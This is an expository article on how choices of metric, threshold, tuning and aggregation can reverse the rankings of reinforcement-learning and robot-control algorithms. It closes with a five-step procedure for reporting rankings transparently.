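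Tuning changed rankings as well. On 49 datasets, BCQ ranked above IQL with settings based on published recommendations, but below it after Omi and colleagues tuned both. In 92 per cent of algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but on continuous-control tasks the ranking took longer to settle.

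*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) concludes from this sort of evidence that researchers should avoid aggregate results altogether. This goes too far for someone who has to choose one algorithm for many tasks and needs some summary of the results. But it is good advice for someone with one robot and one task, who will find the average over 57 datasets much less useful than the results on the few most similar ones.

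### What counts as success

Success rates also depend on a choice, because a success criterion usually contains a threshold. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, warn that a threshold can produce misleading comparisons between controllers that do a task in different ways. Suppose a robot has to place a cup on a mark. One controller always leaves the cup 2.2 centimetres away. Another leaves it 0.5 centimetres away in half its runs and drops it in the rest. Their success rates are 0 and 50 per cent with a threshold of 2 centimetres, but 100 and 50 per cent with a threshold of 2.5 centimetres, so the ranking reverses.

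The SPECOLA software reports the margin by which each run passes or fails. It uses the same formal language for rules over time that Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied to the bowl-pushing task. In the cup example, the first controller would have a margin of −0.2 centimetres in every run under the stricter threshold, so a reader could see that the ranking depended on a difference of 0.2 centimetres.

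Partial credit can also reverse a ranking. On *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark with real robots, each run can earn up to 10 points for completing stages of a task and loses half a point for each retry. Suppose one robot succeeds in six runs out of ten, with four retries in each success, and earns nothing in the other four runs. It scores 6 × 8 = 48 out of 100. Another robot succeeds in five runs and earns 5 points in each of the other five, all without retries, so it scores 75 and ranks higher on progress despite its lower success rate.

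*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots and checked how often success rate and other metrics favoured different models. The model with the highest success rate on a task also ranked first on another measure, such as path length, collisions or smoothness, in only 34 of 104 comparisons. With five models, chance alone would give about 21. ACT moved most smoothly on all eight tasks but had the highest success rate on only one. Some disagreement is expected, because a robot that barely moves scores well on smoothness and path length.

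*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more worrying reversal in a comparison of eight algorithms for controlling a simulated epidemic. In one experiment, where few people wore masks, TD3 had the best combined rank on median performance and three measures of reliability. Adding ranks on measures of the epidemic itself moved TD3 down to fifth and put a variant of DDPG first. TD3 was reliable, but its results were not especially good for public health. In a second experiment, where more people wore masks, TD3 also did best on the epidemic measures, so the reversal depended on the conditions.

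### When the ranking holds

Some changes of metric do not change the ranking. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to train a humanoid whose walking style a user can adjust. The user sets the relative importance of five goals: saving energy, swinging the arms, lifting the feet, stepping wide and moving smoothly. One training method combines the goals by adding them up in the reward, and the other three combine them later.

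The researchers scored each controller in two ways. The main score counted every step after a fall as zero and averaged over all 300 steps. The alternative averaged only the steps before a fall. The table shows "range", the share of all possible combinations of the five scores that the robot can match or beat with at least one of 50 settings, and "utility", the robot's average score weighted by the user's priorities.

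| Goals combined in | Range, falls counted | Range, upright steps only | Utility, falls counted | Utility, upright steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reward | 0.316 | 0.435 | 0.763 | 0.818 |
| the advantage | 0.109 | 0.158 | 0.568 | 0.610 |
| the gradient (PCGrad) | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.558 | 0.601 |
| the loss | 0.103 | 0.149 | 0.572 | 0.615 |

Leaving out falls raised every score but changed neither ranking. On each of four other measures, Huang and colleagues also found the same winner under both ways of scoring. Combining the goals in the reward won on two of them, and combining them in the advantage won on the other two.

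The ranking was unlikely to change, however, because all four methods fell about equally often, in 7.4 to 8.4 per cent of cases. But suppose one controller scores 0.8 per step and always falls halfway, while another scores 0.6 and never falls. The one that never falls ranks first if falls are counted (0.6 to 0.4) but second if they are left out (0.6 to 0.8). The study is therefore good evidence that falls did not decide this comparison, but weak evidence about comparisons where fall rates differ.

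Other choices in the same study did change which method ranked first. Combining the goals in the reward gave the widest range but was the worst method for changing one aspect of the walk without disturbing the others. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a second software framework with a different humanoid, the same method went from first to last for range.

*DEBATE2CREATE* (2026) is a less clear-cut case. Language models proposed robot bodies and training rewards, and a simulator trained and scored the results. Standard returns include bonuses and penalties that have little to do with distance, so the researchers scored each robot by adding up its distance from the start at every step. This favours robots that get away early. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds ends up 10 metres away, and its average distance from the start is 5 metres. One that runs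 at 2 metres per second for 4 seconds and then stops ends up only 8 metres away, but its average over the same 10 seconds is 6.4 metres, so it scores higher.

To check their choice, the researchers compared this score with the standard return on 1200 runs for each of five robots:

| Robot | Rank correlation | Percentile, by return, of the best run by distance | Runs in both top tens |
|---|---|---|---|
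| Ant | 0.75 | 100.0 | 1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.77 | 99.9 | 3 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 99.9 | 1 |
| Swimmer | 0.39 | 98.2 | 0 |
| Walker | 0.61 | 86.6 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that choosing by distance does not sacrifice standard return. This is fair for the Ant, Half-Cheetah and Hopper, where the best run by distance was at or near the top by return. But about one Walker run in seven had a higher return than the best run by distance. Good robots score well on both metrics, but the two top tens hardly overlap. Because the comparison covers individual trained robots, it doesn't show whether the competing design methods would keep their order if ranked by return.

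Omi and colleagues found closer agreement when they changed only how they chose the runs to average. For each algorithm and dataset, they compared the mean of the best quarter of settings with the mean of five new seeds at one good setting. Kendall's rank correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.94 when they ranked algorithms by the interquartile mean and 0.83 when they used the optimality gap. Both procedures were meant to measure how well a tuned algorithm performs.

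### Reporting a ranking

A researcher can't show a ranking under every conceivable metric, and a researcher who is free to choose afterwards can often find one that favours a new algorithm. A workable procedure is:

1. **Fix the main metric before the final training runs.** Write down the question it should answer, which controller it scores, how long training and episodes last, how falls count, which tasks to include, and how to normalise and combine the scores.
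2. **Tune all the algorithms equally.** Give each the same number of trials, and choose settings on different tasks from those in the comparison where possible.
3. **List the plausible alternatives in advance.** These are the metrics that a reasonable user might have preferred, such as final instead of average return, or success with a slightly looser threshold. Four or five are usually enough.
4. **Publish the ranking under each one.** Include the score of every run, so that readers can calculate summaries that the researcher did not think of.
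5. **Explain any reversal by looking at behaviour.** Find the runs that cause it and watch them.

The fourth step should also show how certain each ranking is. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly sample each task's runs with replacement and re-rank the algorithms, which shows how often each one comes first. When they applied this method to published results on six DeepMind Control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. If two algorithms often swap places under the main metric alone, a swap under another metric may be due to variation between runs.

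When chance does not explain a reversal, examining the behaviour helps to decide which metric to trust. For example, DDPG's large spread on the Half-Cheetah could have several causes. If some seeds never learned to run, a user could train several controllers and keep the best, so the spread would matter little. If controllers learned to run and then got worse, saving earlier versions would help. If the high-scoring seeds had learned to slide along on their backs, the mean would be misleading. The averages in the table are the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires the learning curves and recordings.

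Watching the runs may also show that an algorithm scored well on the main metric by exploiting a loophole. The researcher should still publish the planned ranking, state that the corrected ranking was made after watching the runs, and repeat the comparison with new seeds before relying on the corrected one.
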